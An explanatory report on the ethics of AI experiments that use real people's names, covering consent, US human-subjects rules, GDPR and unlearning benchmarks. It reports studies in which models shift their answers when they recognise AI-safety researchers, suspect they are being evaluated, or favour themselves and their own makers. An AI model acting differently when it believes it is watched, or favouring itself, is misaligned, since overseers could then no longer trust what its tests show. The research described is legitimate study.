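# Ethical standards for experiments on how AI models treat real, named people

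## Experiments that use real people's names, and whom they can affect

Researchers sometimes put a real person's name in a prompt, the text that an AI model responds to, to check whether the response changes. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 that its user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. The model chose what to do in a series of ethical dilemmas and then stated how confident it was that it would really act that way. Its stated confidence was 5.0 percentage points lower when the supposed user was Askell than when the users were ordinary, invented people.

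Askell did not take part in this experiment in any usual sense. Zhong and colleagues contacted nobody whose name they used, and they stress that the effect reveals nothing about the conduct or views of anyone on their list. But her name is attached to a finding that anyone can look up. Research ethics developed around experiments on people, whereas this experiment tests software, and the person is only a stimulus, the part of the prompt that the experimenter varies. In this report, a named person is a real, living, identifiable individual whose name or other identifying detail goes into an experiment on an AI model. What a researcher owes a named person depends a good deal on the role the experiment gives them.

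### Four roles for the named person

The named person can be the supposed user, as Askell was. The task then has nothing to do with them, and the experiment tests whether the model treats them differently anyway. This is a realistic worry, because ChatGPT had access to the user's name in roughly 15% of chats, according to *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2025).

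In other studies, the person is the topic. The model describes them, rates them, or classifies a sentence about them, and the output looks like a judgment of that person.

Experiments can also affect the author of a text when the experimenter withholds the author's name and asks the model who wrote it. This is a form of identity inference, which means working out who a person is, or some trait of theirs, from indirect clues. Zhong and colleagues note that models can already recognise some authors from style alone. A correct answer may itself cause harm, because it removes the author's anonymity.

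Finally, the person can be someone an agent could contact. An agent is an AI model with tools, such as web access or e-mail, that let it act outside the conversation. Unlike a model confined to a chat window, an agent could use a person's e-mail address to reach them, whether or not the experimenter wanted that.

The same person can have two of these roles in one study. For example, a coding agent given a real user's address as background information could send a message to that address if its messaging tools were switched on.

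### Rating politicians and company chiefs

Studies that make real people the topic have become very large. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, January 2026) tested how 16 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) treat 984 politicians. Another model, GPT-5.1, wrote 4,150 sentences with a blank for the politician's name. Each sentence contains enough information to determine the right answer, whoever is named. One begins "Financial disclosures revealed that X maintained undisclosed business ties", and the model being tested must label it a minor lapse, a conflict of interest or a matter requiring investigation. Other sentences concern leadership, the intent behind a policy, or public sentiment. Since only the name changes, any shift in the label comes from the name. With three languages and four ways of wording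 the instructions, the politicians alone produced about 784 million data points.

Each label has a weight. In the misconduct task, a minor lapse counts as 3, a conflict of interest as 2 and a matter requiring investigation as 1. If a model gives these labels probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10% for a name in one sentence, the name scores 0.2 × 3 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1 on that sentence. The researchers subtract the average score of all the politicians on the same sentence and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. They then average the results over sentences and tasks. A final score of −0.5 means that the name scored, on average, half a standard deviation below the mean for the whole group.

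Jacinda Ardern scored highest, at +0.55, and Donald Trump lowest, at −0.87. The group averages were much closer to zero, at +0.040 for politicians from the centre to the left and −0.052 for those on the right and far right. People are therefore most likely to repeat the scores for individuals, even though the paper's main finding about politicians is the difference between political groups. The tests did not include GPT or Gemini models, so the scores do not measure how the best-known chatbots treat anyone.

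Elbouanani and colleagues describe the scores as tendencies of the models, not properties of the people. On privacy, they argue that a public figure's political alignment is already a matter of public record, which is a reasonable but partial answer. In their ethics statement, they also warn about stigma, but they give countries and companies as examples and do not discuss how a published score might affect a politician.

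A smaller study from September 2025 by Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested whether models favour themselves and whatever is connected with them. The researchers gave a model a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had it write one of two names after each. In one version, the names were those of two heads of AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google. The prompt told OpenAI's GPT-4o either that it was ChatGPT, which was true, or that it was a rival model. Each condition had 240 queries.

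When the model had the identity of ChatGPT, it made pairings that favoured Altman over Pichai 38% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. When it had a rival's identity, it did so 9% of the time. When the other name was Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the figures were 80% and 67%. The evidence for self-preference is the difference between the two figures in each pair. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the overall level reflects how well known each man is. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured Pichai about 95% of the time or more under either identity. A headline saying that AI prefers Pichai would be accurate for most of these conditions but would leave out the self-preference that the study tested. The researchers also posted their full transcripts, where a living executive's name appears after words like "dumb" and "terrible".

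### Why name-bias audits are a different case

Name-bias audits, a much older kind of experiment, also swap names. They use invented names to signal race or gender, and they draw conclusions about groups. They are usually vignette studies, which present short descriptions of cases and vary one detail to see how the response changes. In a famous example from 2003, researchers sent employers résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name.

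Legal scholars have since applied the method to chatbots. According to Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024), GPT-4 advised paying about $150 for a used bicycle when the seller had a white-sounding name such as Logan Becker, and $75 when the seller had a Black-sounding name such as Jamal Washington. Eloundou and colleagues replayed stored chats under names typical of two genders and four races. When a user asked for five simple projects for "ece", the model nearly always suggested electrical and computer engineering projects if the user was named Anthony, but suggested early childhood education projects about half the time if the user was named Ashley.

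A fairly good test of which kind of study this is would be whether the researchers could have used another name and made the same claim. They could have done so in the bicycle experiment, as long as the new name had the same associations, so the result is not about any of the real people called Jamal Washington. The finding about Askell required using Askell's name.

Researchers can use real names in an experiment without publishing a person-level result, a finding about one named individual. For example, Elbouanani and colleagues also report that women politicians averaged 0.075 and men −0.019, a comparison that can be published without naming anyone.

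### Who can be affected, and how

These experiments most obviously affect the people they name. Those people can lose privacy when a study gathers their employer, biography and e-mail address in one file and repeatedly sends it to a company's servers. The model may also add details. Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Prompt Privacy* reports that in 2023 Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorised training examples from ChatGPT, some with personal information about dozens of real individuals. False statements are another danger, and sometimes the experimenter creates them by putting a real name into a template about misconduct. Such an accusation matters little inside a private test, but rather more if it becomes public. Published scores can damage someone's reputation or give hostile strangers a pretext for harassment. These harms are foreseeable but not documented, since none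 of the studies described here reports that they happened to anyone.

It is easier to forget the real people who share a name with an invented user. Zhong and colleagues built many of their comparison users from synthetic names and addresses in a first-name-and-surname format, and they acknowledge that some may match real individuals. A made-up address may well belong to someone. If a model writes something false about an invented "John Miller", it has also written it about many real people with that name.

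Experiments can also affect the human raters whom researchers pay to judge what models produce. Eloundou and colleagues asked crowd workers whether pairs of responses showed harmful stereotypes, and they warn readers that some of their paper's content may be disturbing. They showed the workers only chats from public datasets, which protected the users whose chats were private. In a study of named people, raters may also read invented claims about someone they have heard of and believe them.

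An agent can draw in research bystanders, people whom a study may affect even though they are neither participants nor researchers. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, describes an example from security research, the "Hypocrite Commits" case. University of Minnesota researchers deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux project without first asking the community, whose members objected. An agent that e-mails a named person, or that person's colleagues, could put them in a similar position, harming them through unwanted contact and possibly also through a false message.

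The last group these experiments can affect is the people who read the results. They may mistake a model's score for a fact about the named person, or learn that a certain name makes a model more helpful with questionable requests and start using that name.

### Consent, review and the Belmont principles

The usual terms in research ethics were designed for study participants. Consent is a person's free agreement to take part after learning what the study involves. An institutional review board, or IRB, is the US committee that reviews research on people; other countries usually call it an ethics committee. Deception means giving participants false information or hiding something important from them. In a debriefing afterwards, the researchers explain what was false or withheld and correct any resulting false beliefs.

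In one experiment, researchers had language models pose as real users of a Reddit forum and try to change other members' minds. Trott explains in *Informed consent is central to research ethics* that nobody informed the members, so they could not consent, and that the false identities deceived them. An experimenter who tells a model that its user is Amanda Askell also says something untrue, but no human participant believes it. Deception becomes a concern again once the model's words reach a person.

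These practices are based on three principles from *The Belmont Report*, a 1979 statement hosted online by the US Department of Health and Human Services. The Harvard Law School Project on Disability's *Belmont Report Plain Language Summary* lists them as respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means keeping harm low and making sure the likely benefit justifies it. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

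Respect, beneficence and justice all apply to some degree to a named person, even one who never meets the researcher. Respect is a reason to ask the person's permission, or at least to tell them about the experiment. Beneficence is a reason to consider whether the published finding needs to include the name. Justice perhaps raises the most uncomfortable problem, because models have the most information about famous people. The same few politicians, executives and researchers are therefore likely to appear in many studies, while the benefits go to users in general.

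### A data subject who is not a human subject

Whether the formal duties apply depends partly on who counts as a human subject. The US rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator either obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person and uses it, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

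The word "private" narrows this definition considerably. An older federal wording that FindLaw reproduces covers information that someone gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record. A senator's party and the employer listed on a researcher's website are not private in this sense. An experimenter who types such facts into a prompt and contacts nobody probably has no human subject under this definition.

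Whether European data protection law covers someone depends instead on the data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject, even if the information is public. MIDAS's *Ethics, Privacy, and Compliance*, a chapter of an online guide to AI in research, notes that the GDPR can apply even to text collected from the web if identifiable individuals wrote it. A well-known researcher's name, employer and published address are therefore personal data, and she can be a data subject in a study where she is not a human subject. Conversely, someone who answers a fully anonymous questionnaire has interacted with the investigator but may leave no personal data. The definitions of human subject and data subject both exclude the dead, including a few of the politicians in the 2026 audit, such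 as Alexei Navalny and Silvio Berlusconi.

### No specific standard found

A limited search found no standard written specifically for experiments that show AI models real people's names, though a little-known one may exist.

The closest general rules are in the code of ethics of NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference. Authors must follow their institution's review process when researchers, or a technical system, interact directly with human participants. Anyone who creates a dataset with real data about real people should ask for explicit consent or explain why they could not. Authors should also say whether their approach could help someone impersonate public figures. The review rule clearly covers an agent that writes to participants. A name typed into a prompt doesn't fit neatly under any of the three rules, although a list of real people with their biographies and addresses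 closely resembles a dataset.

Other guidance is less specific. *The Only Way is Ethics* (2024) presents a practical but general guide for researchers who work with language models. In August 2026, the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) was still pointing to guidelines from 2019, which predate today's chatbots. The *Exploratory Workshop Summary Report* (2024) from the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) records challenges in applying the Belmont principles and the federal rule to research involving AI.

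Security conferences have gone furthest in asking about people who are not participants, but Hantke and colleagues found that the four leading conferences differ in what they require. One of them, USENIX Security, made an ethics section compulsory in 2025 and rejected over 20% of papers in the first cycle, mostly because the section was missing. For studies of named people, much is left to each team's own ethics statement. Zhong and colleagues use theirs to address what their results mean for the people named, but the politician audit, which uses far more names, does not.

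## Deciding whether a real name is needed

If researchers can answer their question with an invented person, they have no good reason to involve a real one. Invented people are enough for many studies, such as name-bias audits. The strongest evidence that they are sometimes not enough comes from a study published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, in which Claude was told that its user was Amanda Askell.

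### When a model recognises its user

Zhong and colleagues used 280 identities in four groups of 70. The first group were well-known people in AI, whom the researchers picked by hand, favouring safety specialists. The second were famous people from outside AI, mostly actors, footballers and singers. The third represented ordinary users and came from a synthetic dataset of American personas. The last were "affiliation twins", invented people with the same employers as the well-known AI figures.

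Each twin has the same name as one of the ordinary users. For example, the twin of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also works at MIRI but has the name of an invented student in the ordinary group. Because the student and the twin share a name, any difference in how the model treats them comes from the employer. Any difference in how it treats the twin and Yudkowsky comes from the name, since both work at MIRI.

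Most of the tests ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which gives the model the e-mail address of any logged-in user. To identify the user to the model, the researchers filled in an address, named the working folder after the user, and added a memory file with the user's name and employer or occupation. To check that the model could connect the name to a real person, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what it knew about its user, and it recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people.

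The user's identity was not directly relevant to any of the four tasks. One task used the ethical dilemmas. In the others, the model estimated its chances of solving very hard exam questions, graded a chatbot's answers out of ten, and responded to borderline requests, such as one for help with a convincing hoax "for educational purposes". The researchers used the same items for every identity, about 100 per task. They averaged the results for each identity and subtracted the average for ordinary users.

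With the well-known AI figures, the model's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 1.4 percentage points on average. Its estimated chance of solving the exam questions fell by 1.5 points, and its grades fell by 0.11 out of 10. The share of dilemma trials in which it reasoned before stating its confidence rose by 4.0 points. The twins moved the results in the same direction but by less, so the employer explains only part of the effect. Fame alone doesn't explain the effect, because in a run of the dilemmas with reasoning switched off, the celebrities from outside AI raised the model's confidence by only 0.24 points.

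The effects are small, and the averages overstate how much a name matters across everything a model does. The researchers chose tasks where they expected an effect and, after a pilot, dropped several that showed none, many of which had fairly objective answers. The direction of the effect still seems reliable. In a cross-check on 24 models from six families, the researchers compared one real name, Askell's, with four invented controls, two of whom had Anthropic addresses. Stated confidence was lower for Askell than for the ordinary controls in 22 models, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. The full roster also lowered confidence by about the same amount in the Chinese model GLM-5.2, although different individuals stood out.

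### Why a job description was an imperfect substitute

If a model treats well-known researchers differently only because it takes them for experts, it would be enough to describe an expert without naming one. Zhong and colleagues tried this with 32 of the twins at leading AI companies, changing one sentence about the person's work. The sentence said that the user ran the systems that route requests, built capability benchmarks, or tested Claude for misaligned behaviour.

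Stating this last kind of expertise lowered the model's confidence by 3.82 points, more than the famous names did on average, but the effect seems to have come about differently. For some of these invented experts, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation in 48% of responses, compared with 1.5% in the trials that the researchers checked from the main experiment. With reasoning switched off, the effect of stated expertise shrank to 1.70 points, 45% of its original size, while the effect of famous names kept 80–83%. A study that used only job descriptions would have found a shift in confidence, but much of it would have reflected how a model behaves when it suspects a test.

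### From invented people to private individuals

If a job description is not enough, an experimenter has several options before using the name of someone who has not consented. The table lists seven kinds of people, roughly in order of how intrusive it is to name them.

| Whose identity | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Invented people | Effects of traits that a name or description signals, such as gender or occupation | Effects of recognising someone |
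| Affiliation twins | What an employer adds | What a known name adds to that |
| The dead | How a model handles what it knows about a person | How it treats a recognised user who could plausibly be typing |
| The researchers themselves | Effects of recognition, if the model knows them | Whether the result holds beyond a few similar people |
| Volunteers | Effects of recognition in a wider range of people | Whether people who declined would get the same treatment |
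| Public figures | Effects of recognition where the model knows most | How it treats people it barely knows |
| Private individuals | Whether it memorised rare personal details | Effects of recognition, if it knows nothing about them |

Affiliation twins are only slightly more intrusive than other invented people, mainly because a made-up employee of a small organisation may match a real one.

Dead people are a good choice when the person is the topic, because a model can have a lot of information about them. They work poorly as users, since a model that recognises the user as a dead singer has every reason to treat the situation as false. Zhong and colleagues removed dead people from their celebrity group. Relatives may also care what a model writes about someone who has died.

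Researchers can most easily start with their own names. Zhong and colleagues print a sample memory file that describes a co-author, Jacob Steinhardt. A pilot on the team's own names could show whether names have any effect before the researchers use anyone else's. It would work best when the model knows the team, which is more likely in AI research than in most fields. However, a junior researcher may find it hard to refuse to take part.

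Volunteers could supply their real names and addresses, and agree in advance to what the researchers may publish. But people who volunteer are probably more comfortable with attention than those who don't, and a study that needs a specific person can't substitute someone else if that person declines.

Private individuals come last because their names usually add little. If someone doesn't appear in a model's training data, the model can respond only to what the name suggests, as it would with an invented name. The exception is a person who appears in the data a few times, who may also have the most to lose from the attention.

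### Forgetting invented authors and real celebrities

Researchers who study machine unlearning have the longest experience of choosing between invented and real people. Unlearning means removing particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. One motive is the GDPR, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. To test a method, researchers need people whose information the model should lose. In 2024, one team used invented people and another used real ones.

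Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, invented 200 authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each one, and the researchers trained a model on all 4,000. They then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and remember the rest. Because the authors don't exist, the researchers knew exactly where the model had learned about them. They could also train a second model without the authors that the first was meant to forget, and compare the two. One of their measures was the truth ratio:

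R = average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of the right answer in new words

Each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the right one has 0.4, R is 0.25, so the model still gives the right answer a higher probability. After successful forgetting, the ratios should look like those of the second model. This comparison is hardly feasible for a real celebrity, because it would mean removing every page that mentions them from the training data and retraining a large model.

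Maini and colleagues had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. They expected such people to be the ones who ask for removal, and argued that a model's ability to forget a former president or a pop star matters much less.

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could unlearn facts about 200 celebrities, whom the researchers chose by Wikipedia page views. They wanted facts the models had already learned, as would be the case when a real person asks for removal. GPT-4 wrote questions from the celebrities' Wikipedia pages, and the researchers kept only those that the open model LLaMA3 8B could answer. After unlearning, models still revealed supposedly forgotten facts in response to fill-in-the-blank questions and adversarial prompts.

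Later evidence suggests that Jin and colleagues were right to want experiments to use knowledge the models already have. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared real faces with invented identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, in two models that handle both images and text. The researchers first had to train the models on the invented material. Under identical unlearning settings, the models lost most of that material within the first pass through the data, while their knowledge of real people and places faded much more slowly. This is partly because extra training is easy to undo, since restoring the original model removes every invented person and keeps all its other knowledge.

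Invented people are probably an easier case than real ones, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on real people. A failure on invented people is more informative. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a failure, found without using any real person's medical records. The researchers gave models the faces, documents and relationships of 60 synthetic individuals, then tried to remove five of them. In one model, the best-targeted method cut correct answers to direct questions about those five from 99% to 45%. But the model still correctly answered 76% of the questions that required it to combine several clues, up slightly from 71% before the unlearning.

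If real landmarks are harder for a model to forget than fictitious ones, the test needs real knowledge but not necessarily a real person. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes another unlearning test, *WMDP*, as removing hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity that a model picked up in its general training. RWKU needs celebrities only if forgetting people differs from forgetting other things. Even then, nothing in its design seems to require them to be alive.

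Later tests have followed both approaches. *FAME* (2025) introduced fictional actors for tests in several languages. *PULSE* (2025) tested added and original knowledge separately, using real celebrities the model had been shown to know. *PPU-Bench* (Guang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) raised the number of public figures to 500 and used a language model to sort facts about them into basic, normal and sensitive. In one version of the test, three language models took each person's point of view and voted on which facts that person would want removed. Guang and colleagues call this user-centric, but the preferences are the models' guesses, not those of the 500 people.

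TOFU and RWKU are still in use, and *Confess What You Know* (2026) contains results on both. Its RWKU results are averages over the benchmark's first ten celebrities, as are those in *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). This suggests that some researchers don't need the other 190 names.

### Realism does not always favour real names

There is good reason to use real names in some safety tests. Zhong and colleagues warn that tests full of hypothetical names and made-up companies may miss behaviour that appears only with real, high-stakes identities. But this reason doesn't apply to every other kind of study, so real names aren't always better just because they are more realistic.

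Most users are not famous, so an invented name is realistic in a study of ordinary users. The 70 celebrities from outside AI were useful because they showed that fame alone was not the cause, but a later study of the model's confidence would gain little realism by adding more. A real name can also come with unrealistic details. Zhong and colleagues constructed work addresses for the well-known AI figures from their names and employers, and acknowledge that Askell's actual address is probably different.

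Sometimes the realistic cue is a person's conversation rather than their name. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a new question, for instance about a medical symptom or a starting salary, to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The answer should have been the same for everyone, but the two models they tested recommended lower salaries for non-White applicants, based only on the earlier conversation. Typing "Jamal" or "Logan" into a prompt would have missed this, even if the name belonged to a real person.

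Real subjects also make an experiment harder to control, because it is unclear where knowledge about a subject ends. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that must forget the Harry Potter books, and may or may not have to forget fan sites about them too. Invented subjects are easier to separate, although they need care. When Maini and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to invent authors, most were born in the 1970s and wrote books with words like "echoes" and "whispers" in the title. The researchers fixed this by setting birthplace, birth year, genre and other details in advance, but some regularities survived. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that training a model only on the authors it should remember can also teach it something about those it should forget.

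An experiment needs to use the real names only of those its claim depends on, and these may be organisations rather than people. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers more leniently. The study had to use real companies because no model has an invented maker. It did not need a real person as its subject, though some of the stories inevitably mention people such as Elon Musk.

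### A necessity test for reviewers

A reviewer can ask the researchers to state their main claim in one sentence, and then ask them four questions. This is a proposed test, not an established rule.

1. Would the claim still hold if an invented person with the same traits and employer took the real person's place? If so, the study should use invented people.
2. Does the claim depend on something the model already knows about the person, and have the researchers checked that it knows it?
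3. Could a company, a landmark, a dead person or someone who agrees to take part serve just as well?
4. How many names does the claim need, and which facts about each person?

The study by Zhong and colleagues meets the standard for using real names because it claims that models treat users they recognise differently from similar users they don't. Invented people can't replace recognised ones, as the results for the twins confirmed. The researchers also checked what the model could recall. Companies, landmarks and dead people wouldn't work as substitutes either, because companies and landmarks don't use chatbots and dead people are implausible users.

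The study does less well on consent and on the number of people it named. Some well-known AI researchers might have agreed to take part, and 140 real people is a lot. The effect on stated confidence varied between the AI figures with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, including sampling noise. With only 20 of these figures, the standard error of the average would have been about 1.6 ÷ √20, or 0.36 points, so a shift of 1.4 points would still have been clearly detectable. Using fewer names would have made it harder to establish the change in how often the model reasoned, and would have provided less information about differences between people. The cross-check on 24 models used only one real name.

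OFFSIDE, a 2026 test of whether models can unlearn misinformation, fails on the first two questions. Guang and colleagues describe it as a collection of football transfer rumours that researchers must first train into the model, and Chew and colleagues count 80 real people among its subjects. Because the model learns the rumours during the experiment, the test loses the main scientific advantage of using real people. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* makes the same point about RWKU, where training the facts in "would defeat the benchmark's intent". The test also requires teaching a model doubtful claims about real people, though transfer rumours are fairly harmless.

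The best defence of using real footballers in OFFSIDE is that the model already knows true facts about them, and a rumour linked to those facts may be harder to remove than one about someone the model doesn't know. This is plausible, but showing it would require a comparison with a matched set of invented footballers. The invented footballers alone would be enough to test the simpler claim that a method can remove a rumour the researchers have just put in.

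## Finding out whether ethics review applies

Even a study that needs real names may not need an ethics board's approval. In the United States, that usually depends on the Common Rule, the federal regulation that the earlier definition of a human subject comes from. Researchers can work through the rule by asking whether they have to follow it, whether their project counts as research, whether it has a human subject, and whether an exemption applies.

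### Who has to follow the Common Rule

The Common Rule covers research on human subjects that a federal agency carries out, funds or regulates, if that agency has adopted the rule, according to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A university team with a federal grant has to follow it. Independent researchers and companies that pay for their own experiments usually don't, though other laws may still apply to them. A university can also require review of research that has no federal funding.

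Mollen argues in *LLMs beyond the lab* (2025) that this gap also affects academic research. If a company collects data about people without asking them and then publishes it, university researchers can use information they could not have collected themselves. In joint projects, it may also be unclear who is responsible for protecting people.

The requirements of the European Union's AI Act depend on the AI system rather than on who funds the work. Mollen lists the Act's conditions for testing high-risk systems in the real world, outside the supervised schemes called regulatory sandboxes. They include getting informed consent, giving vulnerable people extra protection, and deleting the data of anyone who withdraws. The organisation must also submit a testing plan to a market surveillance authority and register it in an EU database.

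These conditions apply to companies too, but they probably don't cover most experiments with names. Typing a politician's name into a chatbot in a laboratory is not a real-world test, and an ordinary chatbot is not usually a high-risk system. The conditions are more likely to cover an agent that screens real job applicants and e-mails them.

### Is it research?

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An experiment that compares 280 user identities to learn how models treat people they recognise fits this definition easily.

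A reporter who asks a chatbot about one senator and publishes the answers is probably not doing research in this sense. The rule excludes journalism, biography and similar work that focuses "directly on the specific individuals about whom the information is collected". Draft guidance that HHS issued in July 2018 explains that a biographer may set out to show that someone doesn't deserve a good reputation, so a duty to minimise harm to that person would make little sense. These fields usually have their own codes of ethics.

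The exclusion depends on the purpose of the work, not the department it comes from. According to the guidance, even a medical case report could qualify if it only describes one unusual case. But an ethnographer who interviews individuals to understand their community is still doing research.

Tests of how AI models treat individual people are harder to classify. A project resembles journalism if it aims to expose what a chatbot tells people about one executive, but the same prompts look like research if the aim is a general claim about models. The guidance discusses generalisations about people rather than software, so it is arguable whether claims about models count. But most audits aim at general knowledge, and auditors would be unwise to rely on the exclusion for journalism.

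### Is there a human subject?

A human subject must be a living individual, so the model does not qualify. Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested 30 "LLM-participants" per condition in the main experiments of *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, but these were simulated and need no ethics board.

Someone can become a human subject through interaction, intervention, or identifiable private information. HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines interaction to include any "communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject". Intervention includes changing a person's surroundings for research.

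The definition of a human subject covers only people "about whom" a researcher obtains information, a condition that is easy to overlook. If a researcher e-mails a shop to ask when it opens, the researcher learns about the shop, not about the person who answers. Boards can therefore decide that a study has no human subjects even though it sends messages to people.

Fame in itself doesn't determine whether information is private, so a film star's medical record is private information and an unknown person's public blog isn't. The definition applies less clearly to a trait that a model infers, such as an illness it guesses from someone's writing style. The rule includes private information that an investigator "generates", but it describes private information in terms of behaviour that people expect nobody to observe and facts they expect to stay confidential. The rule also requires federal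 agencies to consider, at least every four years, whether particular analytic techniques produce identifiable private information, and to publish a list of those that do.

### Does an exemption apply?

Some research on human subjects is exempt from most of the rule's requirements. Three of the exemptions are relevant here.

One exemption covers surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour. It applies if the researchers record the responses without identifying participants, or if disclosure could not reasonably expose participants to legal liability or damage their finances, careers or reputations. If neither condition is met, the exemption can still apply if an IRB carries out a limited review of the privacy protections. A simple survey that asks people to rate a model's answers could qualify.

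Another exemption covers brief, harmless interventions, such as playing an online game, with adults who agree in advance. If the study deceives them, they must also have agreed that they might be deceived.

The third concerns information that already exists. Researchers can use identifiable private information if it is publicly available, or if they record it in a way that hides people's identities, don't contact the people, and won't re-identify them. This last condition is a serious obstacle for studies of identity inference. A team that removes the names from private e-mails and then asks a model to work out who wrote them is trying to re-identify people, which the condition forbids.

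The exemptions are narrower for children. The exemption for harmless interventions doesn't apply to them, and the one for surveys covers only educational tests and observation of public behaviour in which the researchers take no part. But the exemption for existing information still applies. *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, by Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, discusses a plan to collect public videos in which children promote beauty products. The university's IRB approved the plan as exempt. Two ethicists reviewed it independently. One doubted that it involved human subjects, while the other raised ten issues, including possible harm to the community.

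### Three experiments, three answers

Suppose researchers name a senator and her party in a prompt and study how the model's tone changes. This is research, but public facts in a prompt do not make her a human subject, so the study needs no exemption. She could become a human subject if the model produced her unlisted phone number and the researchers kept it, because they would then have obtained identifiable private information.

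If researchers ask a private person for their unpublished diary or e-mail, they interact with the writer and obtain information about them. If they get the text from someone else, it is still private, and it is identifiable as long as they can readily find out who wrote it. Leaving the name out of the prompt doesn't change this, because the definition depends on what the investigator can find out. In both cases the writer is a human subject, and the study needs review unless an exemption applies.

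The rule doesn't mention software that writes on an investigator's behalf, but if an agent e-mails someone, it would be hard to argue that the message is not communication just because a model composed it. If the researchers study whether recipients believe the message, the recipients are human subjects. If they record only whether the agent sends it, they may have obtained no information about anyone, although a real person still has to deal with the e-mail. The survey exemption could cover an honest message with a few harmless questions. The exemption for harmless interventions could not cover an unexpected message, because the recipient has not agreed to take part.

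### What Transluce's ethics statement settles

Zhong and colleagues' study of user identities probably had no human subjects under the Common Rule. Their ethics statement says the study involved "no recruitment of, intervention on, or contact with any person", which rules out the first way of becoming a human subject. They also say that they described the well-known people using only public information, which mostly rules out the second. Some of the e-mail addresses they used were invented and others were real. A language model searched the web for addresses that the AI figures had published, and found one for 59 of the 70.

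But the statement covers what the researchers put into the prompts, not what the models might have produced. In one test, they asked a model what it knew about its user, and they posted the transcripts of their runs online. If the model had revealed something private and accurate about someone, the researchers would have obtained it, and anyone could have read it.

The statement also doesn't mention an IRB, so it reflects the researchers' own judgment rather than an independent decision. A researcher who is unsure can describe the plan to a board and ask whether it counts as human-subjects research. This would have been useful for a study with 140 real people, even if the answer seemed obvious.

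A study can put people at risk even if it never contacts them. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their results "attach behavioral effects to named living individuals". Because nobody contacted these people, they had no chance to object or to prepare for questions about the findings. The Common Rule even gives researchers a mild incentive not to contact them, because writing to someone is communication, and that person may become a human subject if the study then uses information from the reply.

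### The father in the twin survey

Review boards have overlooked people outside a study before. In 1998, a father opened an envelope from Virginia Commonwealth University and found a questionnaire for his daughter, who was in a long-running study of twins. It included questions about her parents. According to *Imputing Parental Genotypes Through Mendelian Imputation*, one reportedly concerned whether her father had depression. He complained to the federal Office for Protection from Research Risks that nobody had asked for his consent.

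The office concluded that the university's IRB had not sufficiently considered whether relatives were human subjects. In January 2000, the office suspended human-subjects research at the university. *Secondary subjects still need IRB consideration* (2003) reports that more than a thousand studies were affected and that the last restrictions remained until spring 2001. Amber gives a milder account in *Case at VCU Brings Ethics To Forefront*, writing that the university's studies resumed by the end of January 2000.

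The case shows that a board has to consider whether the father was a human subject. It doesn't prove that he was, though people sometimes treat it as proof. In VCU News' *OPRR approves VCU's revised MPA* (2000), the university attributed the suspension to administrative deficiencies in its IRB, not to harm or improper care. Dale Hammerschmidt, who ran education in human-subjects protection at the University of Minnesota, said that many people disagreed that the father was a subject, because the daughter's answers about him would have been hearsay.

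Federal advisers have considered whether people mentioned in a study count as its subjects. NIH's *Protection of Third Party Information in Research* (2001) uses "third parties" for people whom a participant gives information about, such as a spouse or friend. According to *Are third parties due protection*, the NIH panel recommended that investigators check whether they need the information, and recruit the third party as a research subject if verifying it is important. NHRPAC's *Clarification of the Status of Third Parties When Referenced by Human Subjects* (2002), which was a separate committee's advice and not official policy, concluded that mentioning someone in a study does not necessarily make them a subject. Levine, one of the committee's advisers, said that asking a participant how her father's early heart attack had affected her is very different from asking her to hand over his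 medical record.

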